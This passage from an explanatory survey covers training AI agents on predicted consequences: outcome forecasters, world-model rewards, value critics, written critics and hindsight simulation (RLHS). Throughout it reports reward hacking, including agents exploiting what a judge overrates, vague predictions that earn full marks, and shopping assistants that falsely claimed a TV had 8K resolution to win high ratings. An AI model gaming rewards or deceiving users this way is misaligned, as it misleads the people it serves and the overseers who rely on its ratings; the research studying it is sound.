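The main accuracy figures come from proposals that nobody had written to score well with the predictor. Wang and colleagues came closer to real use with an eight-round test, in which the system used forecasts to pick experiments and the results informed later forecasts. Past records raised the best gain found by 15.8% when they came from the same environment and by 11.6% when they came from other environments. But every proposal came from a fixed pool of experiments with known results, so the forecasts affected which proposals the system picked but not what was proposed.

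As with the surrogate index, training an agent on the forecasts would change what it proposes. Suppose the predictor overrates one type of proposal by 0.5, that this type made up one in 1,000 past proposals, and that errors on the rest average zero. The average error on past proposals is then 0.0005, too small to show up in an ordinary test. If training raises that type's share to 60% of the agent's proposals, the average error rises to 0.3. This could happen if, for example, past winning programs often combined several models and the agent learned to make its code look as if it did the same, even where that brings no benefit.

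Existing tests give only weak evidence of how large this effect would be. ForeCritic's accuracy fell from 79.4% to 71.5% on pairs in which both programs were new to it, but the same model before training also did 6.4 points worse on those pairs, so they may simply have been harder. The 70.3% figure is the closest to a test under optimisation, because it comes from programs that an agent ran while ForeCritic was choosing among the agent's proposals. When ForeCritic was at least 70% confident, it was right 80.0% of the time on those programs, against 86.8% on the main test. However, the tasks were also different, and the agent had not been trained on ForeCritic's scores. Such training would put much more pressure on the forecasts.

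Lee and colleagues also calculate how far considering more candidates can compensate for an inaccurate judge. In their idealised model, a judge that assesses 61.5% of pairs correctly needs 907 candidates to match a judge with 79.4% accuracy and eight candidates. More candidates always help in this model because it assumes that the correlation between scores and true values doesn't change with the number of candidates. That assumption would fail if an agent learned what the judge overrates.

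As a partial safeguard, MLE-World's search procedure actually runs a program when the model's prediction of whether and how it will fail is uncertain. It also runs any program whose predicted score would be a new best, regardless of the model's confidence. This second rule tests the predictions for which an overestimate would do the most damage. Such a check is practical when a run takes hours, but the same check on career advice would take a year.

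### Learning from the gap between predicted and observed states

Some consequences arrive almost at once. An agent that opens a drawer sees what is inside, and a customer-service agent soon gets the customer's reply. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) uses these observations to train the agent's own ability to predict. The agent first acts in its environment, which produces a record of situations, actions and next states. It then goes back over the record, reasons about each action and writes down the next state it expects. Its reward is

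1 if d(predicted state, observed state) < τ, and 0 otherwise

where d is a distance between two texts and τ is a threshold. To compute d, an *embedding model* turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. No person or language model grades the prediction.

This training raised success on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, from 13.0% to 32.6%, and on τ²-Bench, a customer-service test, from 31.9% to 38.8%, without any reward for completing tasks. After ordinary reinforcement learning on task success, the agents reached 87.9% and 43.7%, compared with 81.0% and 38.0% without the prediction stage. A control trained on the same data but rewarded only for correctly formatted answers barely improved.

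The paper claims that this reward is harder to game than one from a language model judge that compares the two states. In one example, the agent predicted that after walking to a countertop it would see a description of the countertop's contents. The judge gave this full marks, although the prediction named no object and could never be wrong. Agents trained with a judge that could give partial credit succeeded on 3.6% of household tasks, which is worse than with no training. Agents trained with a judge restricted to yes or no succeeded on 14.5%.

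These results support the claim for one judge model in two environments, but they measure task success, not how often the trained model exploited each reward. The embedding distance hardly changes when a structured reply from a software tool lacks a field, so the researchers measured word overlap for those replies instead. They also warn that a loose threshold encourages vague predictions, as they found the judge did.

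Human annotators, judging independently of the reward, accepted 67% of the trained agent's predictions on household tasks and 61% on customer service, up from 11% and 13% before training, so most of the improvement was real. The corresponding figures under the training reward were 76.2% and 73.8%. The gap between the two measures grew from about 6 points before training to between 9 and 13 points after it. Some gaming of the reward would produce that pattern, but so could chance, with only 100 predictions per model in each environment.

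The agent also learns only from states that its own actions have led to, so it may predict rare failures poorly. The method needs a next state to compare with the prediction, and for career advice that is the user's reply, not the user's job a year later. A developer could chain many short predictions together to look further ahead, but the errors can add up. Lee and colleagues prove that if each predicted step is off by at most ε, the error in the final value can reach Hε after H steps, for rewards between 0 and 1. With a 2% error per step, that limit covers the whole range of possible rewards after 50 steps, so the guarantee no longer rules out any error.

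## Critics that judge unfinished work

Developers use the word "critic" for two tools that judge work before its result is known. The *value critic*, introduced earlier, estimates future reward as a single number, which training uses directly. A *written critic* is a language model that tells a human rater in words what is wrong with an output or what will follow from it. Its comments affect training only if they change the rater's judgement.

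### From a running estimate to credit for each step

The value of a state s under a policy π is the average of everything the policy will go on to earn from there:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start from s, follow π]

The r terms are the rewards at future steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The value depends on the policy as well as the state, because a capable agent can succeed with a half-finished job where a weaker one would fail.

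A critic can learn V by waiting for the end of each episode and comparing its estimates with the result. It can also learn after every step from the *temporal-difference target*

r + γV(s′)

where r is the reward for the step just taken and s′ is the state it led to. Learning from one's own later estimate in this way is called *bootstrapping*. The gap between the target and the earlier estimate, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), is also an estimate of the action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average from that state.

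Suppose the career assistant talks to a user three times. The only reward is 1 if the user later has a job, and γ is 1. The critic's estimate starts at 0.50. In the first conversation the assistant asks about savings and childcare, and the estimate rises to 0.60. In the second it recommends a full-time course that the user can barely afford, and the estimate falls to 0.35. In the third it switches to a part-time course, and the user gets a job. The gaps are 0.10, −0.25 and 0.65.

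*Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), the standard method that trains a policy together with a value critic, combines the gaps as

A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later events count.

| Conversation | Credit with λ = 0 | Credit with λ = 0.5 | Credit with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about savings and childcare | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Recommends the full-time course | −0.25 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
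| Switches to the part-time course | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

With λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, and each step's credit is the real result minus the estimate just before that step. The bad recommendation then gets credit for a job that came despite it. With λ = 0, the blame falls on the right conversation, but only because the critic's estimates happened to be right.

### Which errors an agent can exploit

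A wrong value estimate does not always mislead the agent. Suppose the assistant picks course A or course B with equal probability, and their true values are 0.6 and 0.4. Let training adjust one number that raises the probability of A. The *policy gradient*, the average push on that number, weights each sampled result by how the number affects the probability of the sampled action. This factor is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If training first subtracts a baseline b from each result, the average push is

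½ × 0.5 × (0.6 − b) + ½ × (−0.5) × (0.4 − b) = 0.05

whatever b is. With b = 0.5 both samples give a push of 0.05. With an absurd b = 5 they give −2.2 and 2.3, which still average 0.05. The same cancellation works for any policy, provided that the baseline depends on the state and not on the action taken.

A bad baseline therefore adds noise but no bias. According to Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, the extra variance of the gradient is

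E[‖g‖²] × (b − b*)²

where g is the gradient of the action's log-probability and b* is the best possible baseline. Noise can still ruin a training run, but the agent gains nothing by seeking out states that the critic overrates.

The critic's errors no longer fully cancel when its estimate replaces an unobserved part of the return. With λ = 0, the credit for an action is r + γV(s′) − V(s). An error in V(s) still cancels, but an error in V(s′) does not, because the action determines which s′ comes next. If the critic overrates the state after course B by 0.3, B appears to be worth 0.7 and A 0.6. The average push becomes −0.025, and training moves the assistant towards the worse course. With λ between 0 and 1, part of the error still affects the credit.

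*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes value critics as resistant to reward hacking because a baseline leaves the objective unchanged on average. That argument covers λ = 1 with a real result at the end, but not an assistant whose user's job is still a year away. In that case, the last number available is the critic's estimate after the third conversation, and the three gaps between successive estimates add up to that estimate minus the first one. The assistant would be rewarded for ending conversations in states that the critic rates highly.

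### Overestimation from picking the maximum

Older methods had a further problem, which Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (1993). *Q-learning* estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action and uses the target r + γ max Q(s′, a), on the assumption that the agent will take the best action next. If the estimates contain errors, the maximum tends to pick an action with a favourable error. For n actions of equal true value, with independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the maximum is too high on average by

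ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

For ten actions and errors of up to 0.1, the inflation from taking the maximum comes to 0.08, even though the individual errors average zero. The inflated value becomes part of the target for the previous state, where another maximum can inflate it again. Without discounting, ten such steps could add about 0.8.

Hado van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, train two critics and use the lower of their two estimates in the target. If the critics' errors for an action are independent and of the kind above, the lower estimate is too low by ε/3 on average. Underestimating is usually safer than overestimating, because a policy learns to choose overrated actions and avoid underrated ones. Taking the lower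 estimate doesn't correct errors that both critics share, and critics trained on the same data are likely to share many.

PPO's critic estimates the average return of the current policy without taking a maximum, so this bias does not arise in the language-model work below. The main difficulty there has been estimates that fail to distinguish good steps from bad ones.

### Critics lose the order of actions in long tasks

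Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested whether a PPO critic can tell which of two actions is better. They used ALFWorld, the text-based household tasks described earlier, and WebShop, a simulated shop in which an agent searches for a product that meets a customer's description. At a given point in a task, they sampled several actions, played the task to the end several times after each one, and averaged the results. They counted how often the critic ranked two actions in the same order as their averages.

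The critic did best near the end of a task. In the third of states with the most steps still to go, its ranking of actions was close to random, and its estimates explained less of the variation in results. More training did not reliably help. The critic's ranking accuracy rose overall but fluctuated, and its training error fell at first and then rose again. Some of the decline with distance may come from the comparison itself, because early actions often differ little in their chance of success, and averages over a limited number of playthroughs will sometimes put them in the wrong order.

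SCALE adds a second output to the critic, the probability p that the agent will eventually complete the task. It credits each step for raising p and sets p to the real result (1 or 0) at the end. It then weights this credit by how well p has predicted recent results. If 40% of recent attempts succeeded, a critic that always outputs 0.4 has a mean squared error of 0.24. A critic with an error of 0.18 and no overall bias reduces that error by a quarter. SCALE multiplies two measures of this improvement, both 0.25 here, so the weight is only about 0.06 and a mediocre critic has little influence.

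Liu and colleagues also prove that if p is never off by more than ε before the end, the expected credit for an action H steps from the end is off by at most (1 − λ^(H−1))ε. For λ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, this limit is 0.037 at 10 steps and 0.092 at 50. Two actions are sure to keep their expected order only if their true chances of success differ by more than twice the limit, which is 7 percentage points at 10 steps and 18 at 50. Unlike the error from chaining one-step predictions, the error in expected credit never exceeds ε, because each p forecasts the final outcome directly. But ε itself may be large when the end is far away.

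With a model of 7 billion parameters, SCALE completed 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 80.4% and 68.7% for ordinary PPO and 94.5% and 79.7% for the best rival methods. On two tool-use benchmarks, removing the reliability weighting cut the BFCL-v4 score from 51.75 to 48.00 and the AppWorld score from 49.12 to 45.83. Removing the success prediction should leave something close to ordinary PPO, yet that version scored 43.25 on BFCL-v4 against 36.25 for PPO, so part of the improvement may come from something other than the success prediction.

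A critic also learns to predict only the recorded outcome. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, Liu and colleagues used an older convention that can count an attempt as a success if it runs out of steps with a score above zero. A critic that predicted this label perfectly could therefore still overrate unfinished work.

### Value flattening

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found a related failure in mathematical reasoning. They used PPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on maths problems. They then had the model continue 64 of its answers from 19 points in each, 128 to 256 times per point. The share of correct continuations estimated the chance of success at each point. This share often rose or fell sharply between neighbouring points, for instance after a wrong step, while the critic's estimate stayed nearly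 level and sometimes moved in the opposite direction. The researchers call this *value flattening*. It also occurred in FrozenLake, a small maze game where they could compare the critic's estimates with the true values, and it was worse in larger mazes.

They propose two causes. One is that the critic has the same target at every word of an answer, namely the final result R. For an answer with T positions and estimates v₁, …, v_T that average v̄, the training error splits into two parts:

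(1/T) Σ(v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ(v_t − v̄)²

The last term penalises any variation within the answer. For a correct answer (R = 1) with estimates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the error is 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31. Three estimates of 0.5 would give an error of only 0.25, even if 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 were the true chances of success. The true chances would still give the lowest average error over unlimited answers, provided the critic could represent them. The penalty is harmful because real critics learn from limited data and can't fit every state separately.

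The other proposed cause is repetition. Neighbouring states in an answer differ by a single *token*, a word or part of a word, so the critic represents them almost identically. Training on each one therefore changes the network in nearly the same way, and thousands of these similar updates pull nearby estimates together. Li and colleagues measured the updates and found that those from positions further apart were less alike.

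Li and colleagues train the critic at only three points in each answer, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, with a fourth at 95% for long answers. This reduced the critic's squared error at the three main points by 36%, 11% and 21%. Average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks rose from 37.6% with ordinary PPO to 45.6%. Three points at random positions gave 36.6%, slightly worse than ordinary PPO, so using fewer points is not enough without the right spacing. Without the extra point near the end, accuracy was 44.1% and the trained model repeated itself far more often. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the gain over ordinary PPO was smaller, from 48.5% to 50.5%. Li and colleagues did not test agents that use tools, whose states can change much more between steps.

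### Critics that reason before they estimate

A standard value critic reads the unfinished work once and outputs a number. Shan and colleagues argue that one pass does too little computation for some value functions, however large the network. They base this on results in complexity theory, which also suggest that writing out intermediate reasoning could remove the limit. The theory allows much longer reasoning than any practical critic would produce, so it motivates their design but doesn't prove that it will work.

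Their experiments give more direct support. They trained one-pass critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often a fixed model would solve maths problems starting from various unfinished solutions, and repeated each training run ten times. Larger one-pass critics were hardly more accurate, and results varied a lot between runs. A *generative critic*, which reasons in words and then gives a score from 0 to 10, was more accurate at every size and improved with size.

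Such a critic first learns to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then gives it a reward of 1 − (r − v)², where r is the real result (0 or 1) and v is the critic's estimate. The average reward is highest when the estimate equals the true probability. If the true chance is 0.7, an estimate of 0.7 averages a reward of 0.79, while an estimate of 1 averages 0.70. The critic's prompt includes the size and recent success rate of the model solving the problem, because the right estimate depends on which model will continue the work.

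Shan and colleagues then had both kinds of critic pick the best of several possible next steps and checked the picks against repeated continuations:

| Candidate steps | Guessing | One-pass critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The generative critic is clearly better, but it still fails to pick the best of eight steps two times in three. In one example, it scored a partly finished solution 0.6, then lowered the score to 0.1 when the next step wrongly ruled out a valid answer, and its written explanation identified the mistake. The trained policy improved much less than the ranking did. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 51.9% with the generative critic, 50.4% with a one-pass critic and 50.2% with no critic. Each round of training with the generative critic needed about 2.1 times as much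 computation as standard PPO.

### Checking the critic with extra attempts

If a developer can save a task partway through and restart it from that point, the outcomes of real continuations can correct the critic's estimates. *FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) averages the critic's estimate with these outcomes, counting the estimate as one attempt. If the critic scores a state at 0.6 and two continuations from it both fail, the corrected value is (0.6 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.2. The corrected values determine how much credit each stretch of the task receives, and the continuations become training data for the critic.

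Continuations take a lot of compute, so the method estimates where another one would reduce the critic's error most. Its formula combines the critic's apparent error, the variability of results and the number of attempts so far. Most continuations therefore go to states where the critic was confident but wrong, rather than simply to those where it was least sure. After one attempt, a state that the critic rated 0.9 but that ended in failure has a priority of 0.071, compared with 0.031 for a state rated 0.5 that ended in success and 0.005 for a state rated 0.9 that ended in success.

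With a model of 9 billion parameters, FOCUS answered 55.4% of questions correctly on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long document searches. GRPO, the critic-free method described in the previous section, reached 48.2% with the same budget for generating text. The 90% interval for the difference runs from 2.4 to 12.1 points. On DeonticBench, which tests reasoning about legal and other rules, FOCUS scored 56.5% and GRPO 52.4%. On LocBench, where the agent must find the files behind a reported software problem, the difference was not statistically clear. Choosing restart points at random gave 52.7% on DeonticBench, and a competing rule that favours states with mixed results gave 55.9%. Choosing restart points carefully seems to help, but there is little evidence that the formula in FOCUS works better than the competing rule.

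In these experiments λ was 0, so corrected estimates replaced the rest of the return, and an uncorrected error could have misled the agent. Fresh continuations reduced that risk. *ProAct* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further for games such as 2048 and Sokoban, replacing the trained critic with average scores from many quick playthroughs. It uses a random player for these because a language model with 4 billion parameters takes 3 to 6 seconds per move. The estimate is less noisy, but it measures how a random player, rather than the agent, would do from that position. Neither method works for career advice, because nobody can return a user to the second conversation and rerun the following year.

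### Training without a value critic

Many developers have replaced value critics with *group-relative* methods such as GRPO. A critic is often another large network that must be trained before it is useful, and its estimates can be poor for the reasons above. GRPO instead uses the average result of a group of attempts as its baseline. RLOO, a closely related method, compares each attempt with the average of the others.

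Both methods give every step of an attempt the same credit. If an agent runs a good search, then a useless one, and finally answers correctly, both searches get the same reward. The group average is also a baseline only for the start of the task, and Jiang, Li and colleagues point out that the chance of success can change greatly after that. If it is 0.3 at the start and 0.9 after a good search, the baseline is off by 0.6 after the search. They tested an agent that searched for information and found that this mismatch could become large as they allowed more turns. By their variance formula, the mismatch can make the gradient noisier than it would be with no baseline.

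In the FOCUS experiments, agents trained with GRPO also made far fewer tool calls late in training and increasingly submitted answers before they had read the material. Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues suspect that GRPO easily reinforces early submission because it assigns credit to whole attempts, though they did not isolate the cause. They note that some large-scale training is returning to value models, partly because an agent that works for hours can delay its whole group.

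For delayed outcomes, the more serious limitation is that group-relative methods need a result at the end of every attempt. Eight course recommendations to one user would require eight results, but the user can take only one course that year. A developer could use an outcome predictor for the other seven, but the reward would again come from forecasts. A value critic can learn from past users and score a new user's third conversation immediately. That use depends on bootstrapping, where the critic's errors do bias training. The experiments above do not test bootstrapping without outcomes, because each had an automatic check of the final result for every completed attempt.

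### Critics that write for a rater

A generative critic writes down its reasoning, but training uses only its numerical score. A written critic writes comments for a person, who then decides the rating. The rater can immediately check comments about the output itself, such as "this loop never ends" or "the course fee is wrong", but usually cannot check forecasts such as "local employers will not recognise this certificate".

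The best-known critic that writes critiques is CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had just found it. The researchers then used human comparisons of critiques to train a GPT-4 model to find such bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also found more bugs than contractors paid to review code.

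CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and McAleese and colleagues warned that these could cause people to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. However, much of the evidence is about the quality of critiques, and a rater can prefer a critique without rating more accurately after reading it.

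Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured accuracy directly on a different task, checking the facts in AI outputs. An AI assistant improved people's accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. When it showed only the search results and evidence, their trust matched its reliability better. A forecast about a user's career is difficult to present as evidence alone, because no document records what will happen next year.

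Experiments with generative critics give another reason for caution about written forecasts. Shan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to read unfinished maths solutions and estimate the solver's chance of success. Its mean squared error was 0.164, or 0.129 when the prompt described the solver. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate GPT-5's reasoning did about as well, with an error of 0.137 when given the same description. Its error fell to 0.051 only after it was trained on real results. A generative critic for career advice could similarly learn an experienced adviser's style from examples, but a developer would need records of what happened to earlier users to make its forecasts accurate.

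## Showing raters simulated consequences before they judge

Hindsight simulation describes the consequences for the user as if they had already happened, then asks the rater for a judgment. If local employers will not recognise a certificate, for example, the rater reads an account of the user's next year instead of having to imagine it from a written critique. Liang and colleagues built a training method on this idea, *Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation* (RLHS), to prevent what they call *positive illusion*, in which an assistant trained on immediate ratings exaggerates the good sides of an option and plays down the bad ones. In an early workshop paper from 2024, they stressed the benefit of asking people later. RLHS avoids the wait by using a world model to generate the consequences.

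### Foresight value and hindsight value

Suppose a person talks to an assistant until step k and then acts alone. Let s be the state of the world at that point, including facts the person does not know, such as whether local employers need bookkeepers. Let z be the person's state of mind, which covers beliefs and can also cover mood and attention. If r is the reward at each step and γ the discount factor, the N steps that follow bring the total to

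U = γ^k r(s_k, a_k) + … + γ^(k+N) r(s_{k+N}, a_{k+N})

This is the *hindsight value* of one particular future. Let EU(s, z) be its average over all the futures that can follow from s for a person in state of mind z. Liang and colleagues then define two averages of EU, which differ only in where the estimate of s comes from:

foresight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

expected hindsight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from P(s | w)

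Here b(s | z) is what the person believes about the world after the conversation, and P(s | w) is a world model's estimate from its own information w.

The state of mind z appears in both formulas because it determines what the person does next. Someone who leaves with false beliefs may enrol on the wrong course. In the foresight value, z also determines how promising that course looks, so the same false beliefs that lead someone to choose it also make it look like a good choice.

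Suppose web programming leads to a job for 30% of users like this one, and bookkeeping does for 60%. A glowing description of web programming convinces the user that their chance is 80%, so they enrol. After an honest description, they would have chosen bookkeeping and expected a 60% chance. If a job counts as 1 and there is no discounting, the foresight values are 0.8 for the glowing description and 0.6 for the honest one. A world model that isn't given either description might estimate the chances at 40% for web programming and 55% for bookkeeping. Both estimates are wrong, but the resulting hindsight values of 0.4 and 0.55 still rank the honest description higher. More praise for web programming cannot raise the 0.4, because the model's estimate doesn't depend on the description.

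### From a conversation to training data

Liang and colleagues tested the method most fully on an assistant for an online shop. A language model plays a customer who needs a product with one particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The customer sees three options but not their features, and has to ask the assistant about them. After the conversation, the customer reasons about the choice and buys one option or nothing. Under ordinary RLHF, the customer would then rate the service immediately. In RLHS, a world model first generates an outcome, such as the television lacking 8K resolution, and the customer rates the service after learning of it.

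The customer compares the service of two shops instead of scoring each alone, which gives the same kind of data as ordinary RLHF. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and then improved the assistant with PPO. As an alternative, they used *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which makes the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model.

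Raters can be shown some or all of the outcome information. With *partial hindsight*, the customer learns essentially only how the chosen item turned out. With *oracle hindsight*, the customer learns everything about the outcome, including what the other options would have offered. Partial hindsight is closer to ordinary life, where a buyer rarely finds out what a television they didn't buy would have been like.

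One of the paper's examples shows how the ratings can change an assistant's recommendation. A customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Option A had 8K and cost $1,860, option C had 8K and cost $1,438, and option B cost $1,010 but its listing did not specify the resolution. An assistant trained on immediate feedback recommended B and claimed that it had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The assistant trained with partial hindsight recommended C.

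A single simulated future may differ greatly from the average outcome. Suppose bookkeeping has a 60% chance of leading to a job and care work has a 50% chance. A rater who sees one simulated year for each, prefers the one with a job and otherwise tosses a coin will favour bookkeeping only 55% of the time. Over many comparisons the training signal still favours the better option, but only weakly, and good advice will often get a poor rating because the simulated user was unlucky. This hardly matters in the shop, because whether a television has 8K resolution doesn't depend on chance.

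### What the mathematics covers

A simulation has to stop somewhere. A course can affect a whole working life, while the rater may see only its first year. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error that this causes when a rater compares two assistants. Let r̄ and r̲ be the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step. Each step after the cut-off can change the difference between the assistants by at most r̄ − r̲, reduced by the discount factor. Adding up all the missing steps gives

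γ^(N+1)(r̄ − r̲) + γ^(N+2)(r̄ − r̲) + … = γ^(N+1)(r̄ − r̲)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and a reward range of 1, the largest possible difference between two assistants is 10. The paper treats ordinary RLHF as the case N = 0, where the limit on the error is 9. The limit falls to about 1.09 at N = 20 and 0.05 at N = 50.

A second result converts this into how often raters would prefer the better future, assuming they follow the logistic rule that RLHF uses for comparisons. If one future is better by 0.5 points, a rater who could see both in full would prefer it 62% of the time. If the futures are cut off at 20 steps, that rate is only guaranteed to be between 36% and 83%, so the rater might prefer the worse future more often than the better one. With a cutoff at 50 steps, the range is 61% to 63%.

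These limits cover only what happens after the simulation stops, not errors in the simulated steps. If a simulator can misjudge the reward at each step by up to 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the errors for a single future can add up to 0.89 after 20 steps and almost 1.0 after 50. A longer simulation reduces the cut-off error but adds steps that the simulator can misjudge. At 50 steps, the possible simulator error is about 20 times the lemma's limit on the cut-off error.

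### Keeping the conversation away from the simulator

Liang and colleagues also argue that even an inaccurate world model gives the assistant no incentive to manipulate its errors, because those errors do not depend on what the assistant wrote. They add that this independence has to be arranged, for example by leaving the conversation out of the prompt when a language model simulates the outcome. If the prompt includes the assistant's sales pitch, the pitch may influence the simulation as readily as it persuaded the customer, making the simulated year look better than it should.

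If the simulator does not see the conversation, the assistant's wording cannot improve the simulated result of a given decision by the user. But the assistant still influences which decision the user makes, so it can learn to steer users towards options that the simulator overrates, and hindsight simulation does not correct this error. The assistant can also influence the rating directly. In the method as described, the evaluator considers both the simulated outcome and the earlier conversation, so a charming assistant may get a better rating for the same outcome, an effect that the definition of expected hindsight value does not include.

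In a shop, leaving the conversation out of the simulator's input reduces accuracy little, because the outcome depends only on the item and what the customer needs. Career advice is different because the conversation contains facts about the user, such as savings and childcare, and much of the advice's effect comes from what the user learns. If the assistant explains how to apply for a fee waiver, the user may finish a course they otherwise couldn't afford. A simulator that receives only "the user enrolled in bookkeeping" will miss this benefit. A developer could add a short neutral summary, but someone has to write it, and if it repeats the assistant's claims, the assistant again has a reason to distort them.

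### Results with simulated customers

The assistants in the experiments were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small open models from 2023 and 2024. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, gave the ratings and usually acted as the world model. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each assistant and tested the results on 1,200 new scenarios. The 70B model also supplied the "human feedback" in the ordinary RLHF runs, so the experiment compares AI ratings made with and without simulated outcomes.

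They measured the true outcome by a fixed rule. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the item lacks the required feature. An item with the feature earns 1, or, for customers who care about price, the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. Satisfaction ratings use the same scale from −1 to 1. For Llama-2-7B the averages were:

| Training | Source of simulated outcomes | Rating | True utility |
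|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | None | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | The assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | None | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.35 | 0.18 |

During training on immediate feedback, ratings rose almost to their maximum while true utility fell. This is a clear case of a model exploiting the ratings. If every customer had bought something and price had not mattered, a utility of −0.71 would mean that about 86% bought an item without the feature they needed.

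PPO did significantly more damage than DPO (p = 0.0001). DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while PPO keeps generating new responses and scoring them with the reward model, which probably gives it more chances to find claims that customers overrate. SimPO, which also learns from fixed comparisons, did less damage than PPO too, and partial hindsight again raised its utility above zero, to 0.16.

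The utilities under RLHS are positive but low. An assistant that persuaded every customer to buy nothing would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1 whenever a suitable item was available. The score of 0.18 shows that hindsight did more to stop the harm than to make the assistant a good adviser.

The assistant's own model simulated outcomes less accurately than the 70B world model, and using it instead reduced true utility from 0.18 to 0.12. The reported error margins are 0.025 and 0.041, so the difference may be due to chance. This supports the claim that a world model can be useful without being very accurate, at least for questions as simple as whether an item has a feature.

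The other two settings were restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each course has eight attributes, which for web development include career services, mentoring and a portfolio project. In the version published in July 2026, Liang and colleagues report that RLHS substantially improved on RLHF across all three settings. A simulated outcome in the course setting can show whether a course includes career services but not whether those services lead to a job, so the setting is less like the career example than it sounds.

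Training also affected accuracy on some tasks it didn't cover. On HaluEval, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a text contains made-up information, Llama-3-8B originally judged 57% of question-answering examples correctly. This fell to 50% after RLHF, about what guessing would give, and was 58% after RLHS. In the same order, the figures were 58%, 57% and 62% for dialogue, and 58%, 51% and 60% for summaries. RLHS improved slightly on the original model, but overall, most of its lead over RLHF came from avoiding the drop in accuracy that RLHF caused.

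### A test with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then had people use two versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and one on partial hindsight. They recruited 200 participants online and assigned ten to each model in each of ten shopping scenarios. Each participant received a requirement, asked about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and then rated the service. Buyers next learned whether the item met the requirement, while the other participants received no new information. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers said whether they would keep or return the item.

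| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before participants learned the outcome, they rated the two assistants almost equally, so these foresight ratings did not show which assistant was misleading people. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, the first rating had no significant correlation with true utility (p = 0.47), while for the RLHS assistant it did. After participants learned one fact about the product, their rating of the assistant trained on immediate feedback fell from 3.74 to 2.65. People gave these ratings, so the drop does not depend on how well a language model imitates customers.

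The reported p-values, some as low as 4 × 10⁻⁸, probably overstate the certainty. The researchers generated the assistants' replies in advance, so the ten people who used one model in one scenario drew on the same small set of answers. The data are therefore closer to ten independent comparisons than to 200 independent conversations. The assistant trained on immediate feedback made false statements in eight of the ten scenarios, and the RLHS assistant made none. If the false statements in each of those eight scenarios had been equally likely to come from either model, the same model would have made them in all eight only about once in 128 tries. The difference in honesty is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, even counting each scenario only once.

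The participants followed requirements the researchers gave them and learned the result within minutes, without spending their own money or living with a television. The study shows that accurate information after a decision changes ratings, and that a model trained with simulated information of this kind misled fewer people. It does not test whether raters shown a simulated year would reach the same judgement as they would after a real one.

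A smaller study tested whether the 70B model was a fair substitute for people in the training data. For each of ten training scenarios, 30 people talked to the assistants of two shops and chose the shop they preferred. The model's preference matched the majority's in all ten scenarios, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. With only ten scenarios, however, the 95% interval for the true rate of agreement with the majority extends down to 69%. Comparing the model with the majority also hides disagreements among the 30 people. The study examined how customers choose and rate, but did not test whether the simulated outcomes were accurate.

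### How much did the simulator know?

Whether the world model predicted the outcomes or looked them up affects what the experiments can show about delayed outcomes. The assistant's prompt described each product, including details the customer could not see. In the June 2025 version of the paper, Liang and colleagues do not state whether the world model received the same descriptions, and they do not print the prompt that produced the outcomes. They write that the method works without privileged information on real outcomes, which could mean that the world model had only the information the assistant had, including the product descriptions.

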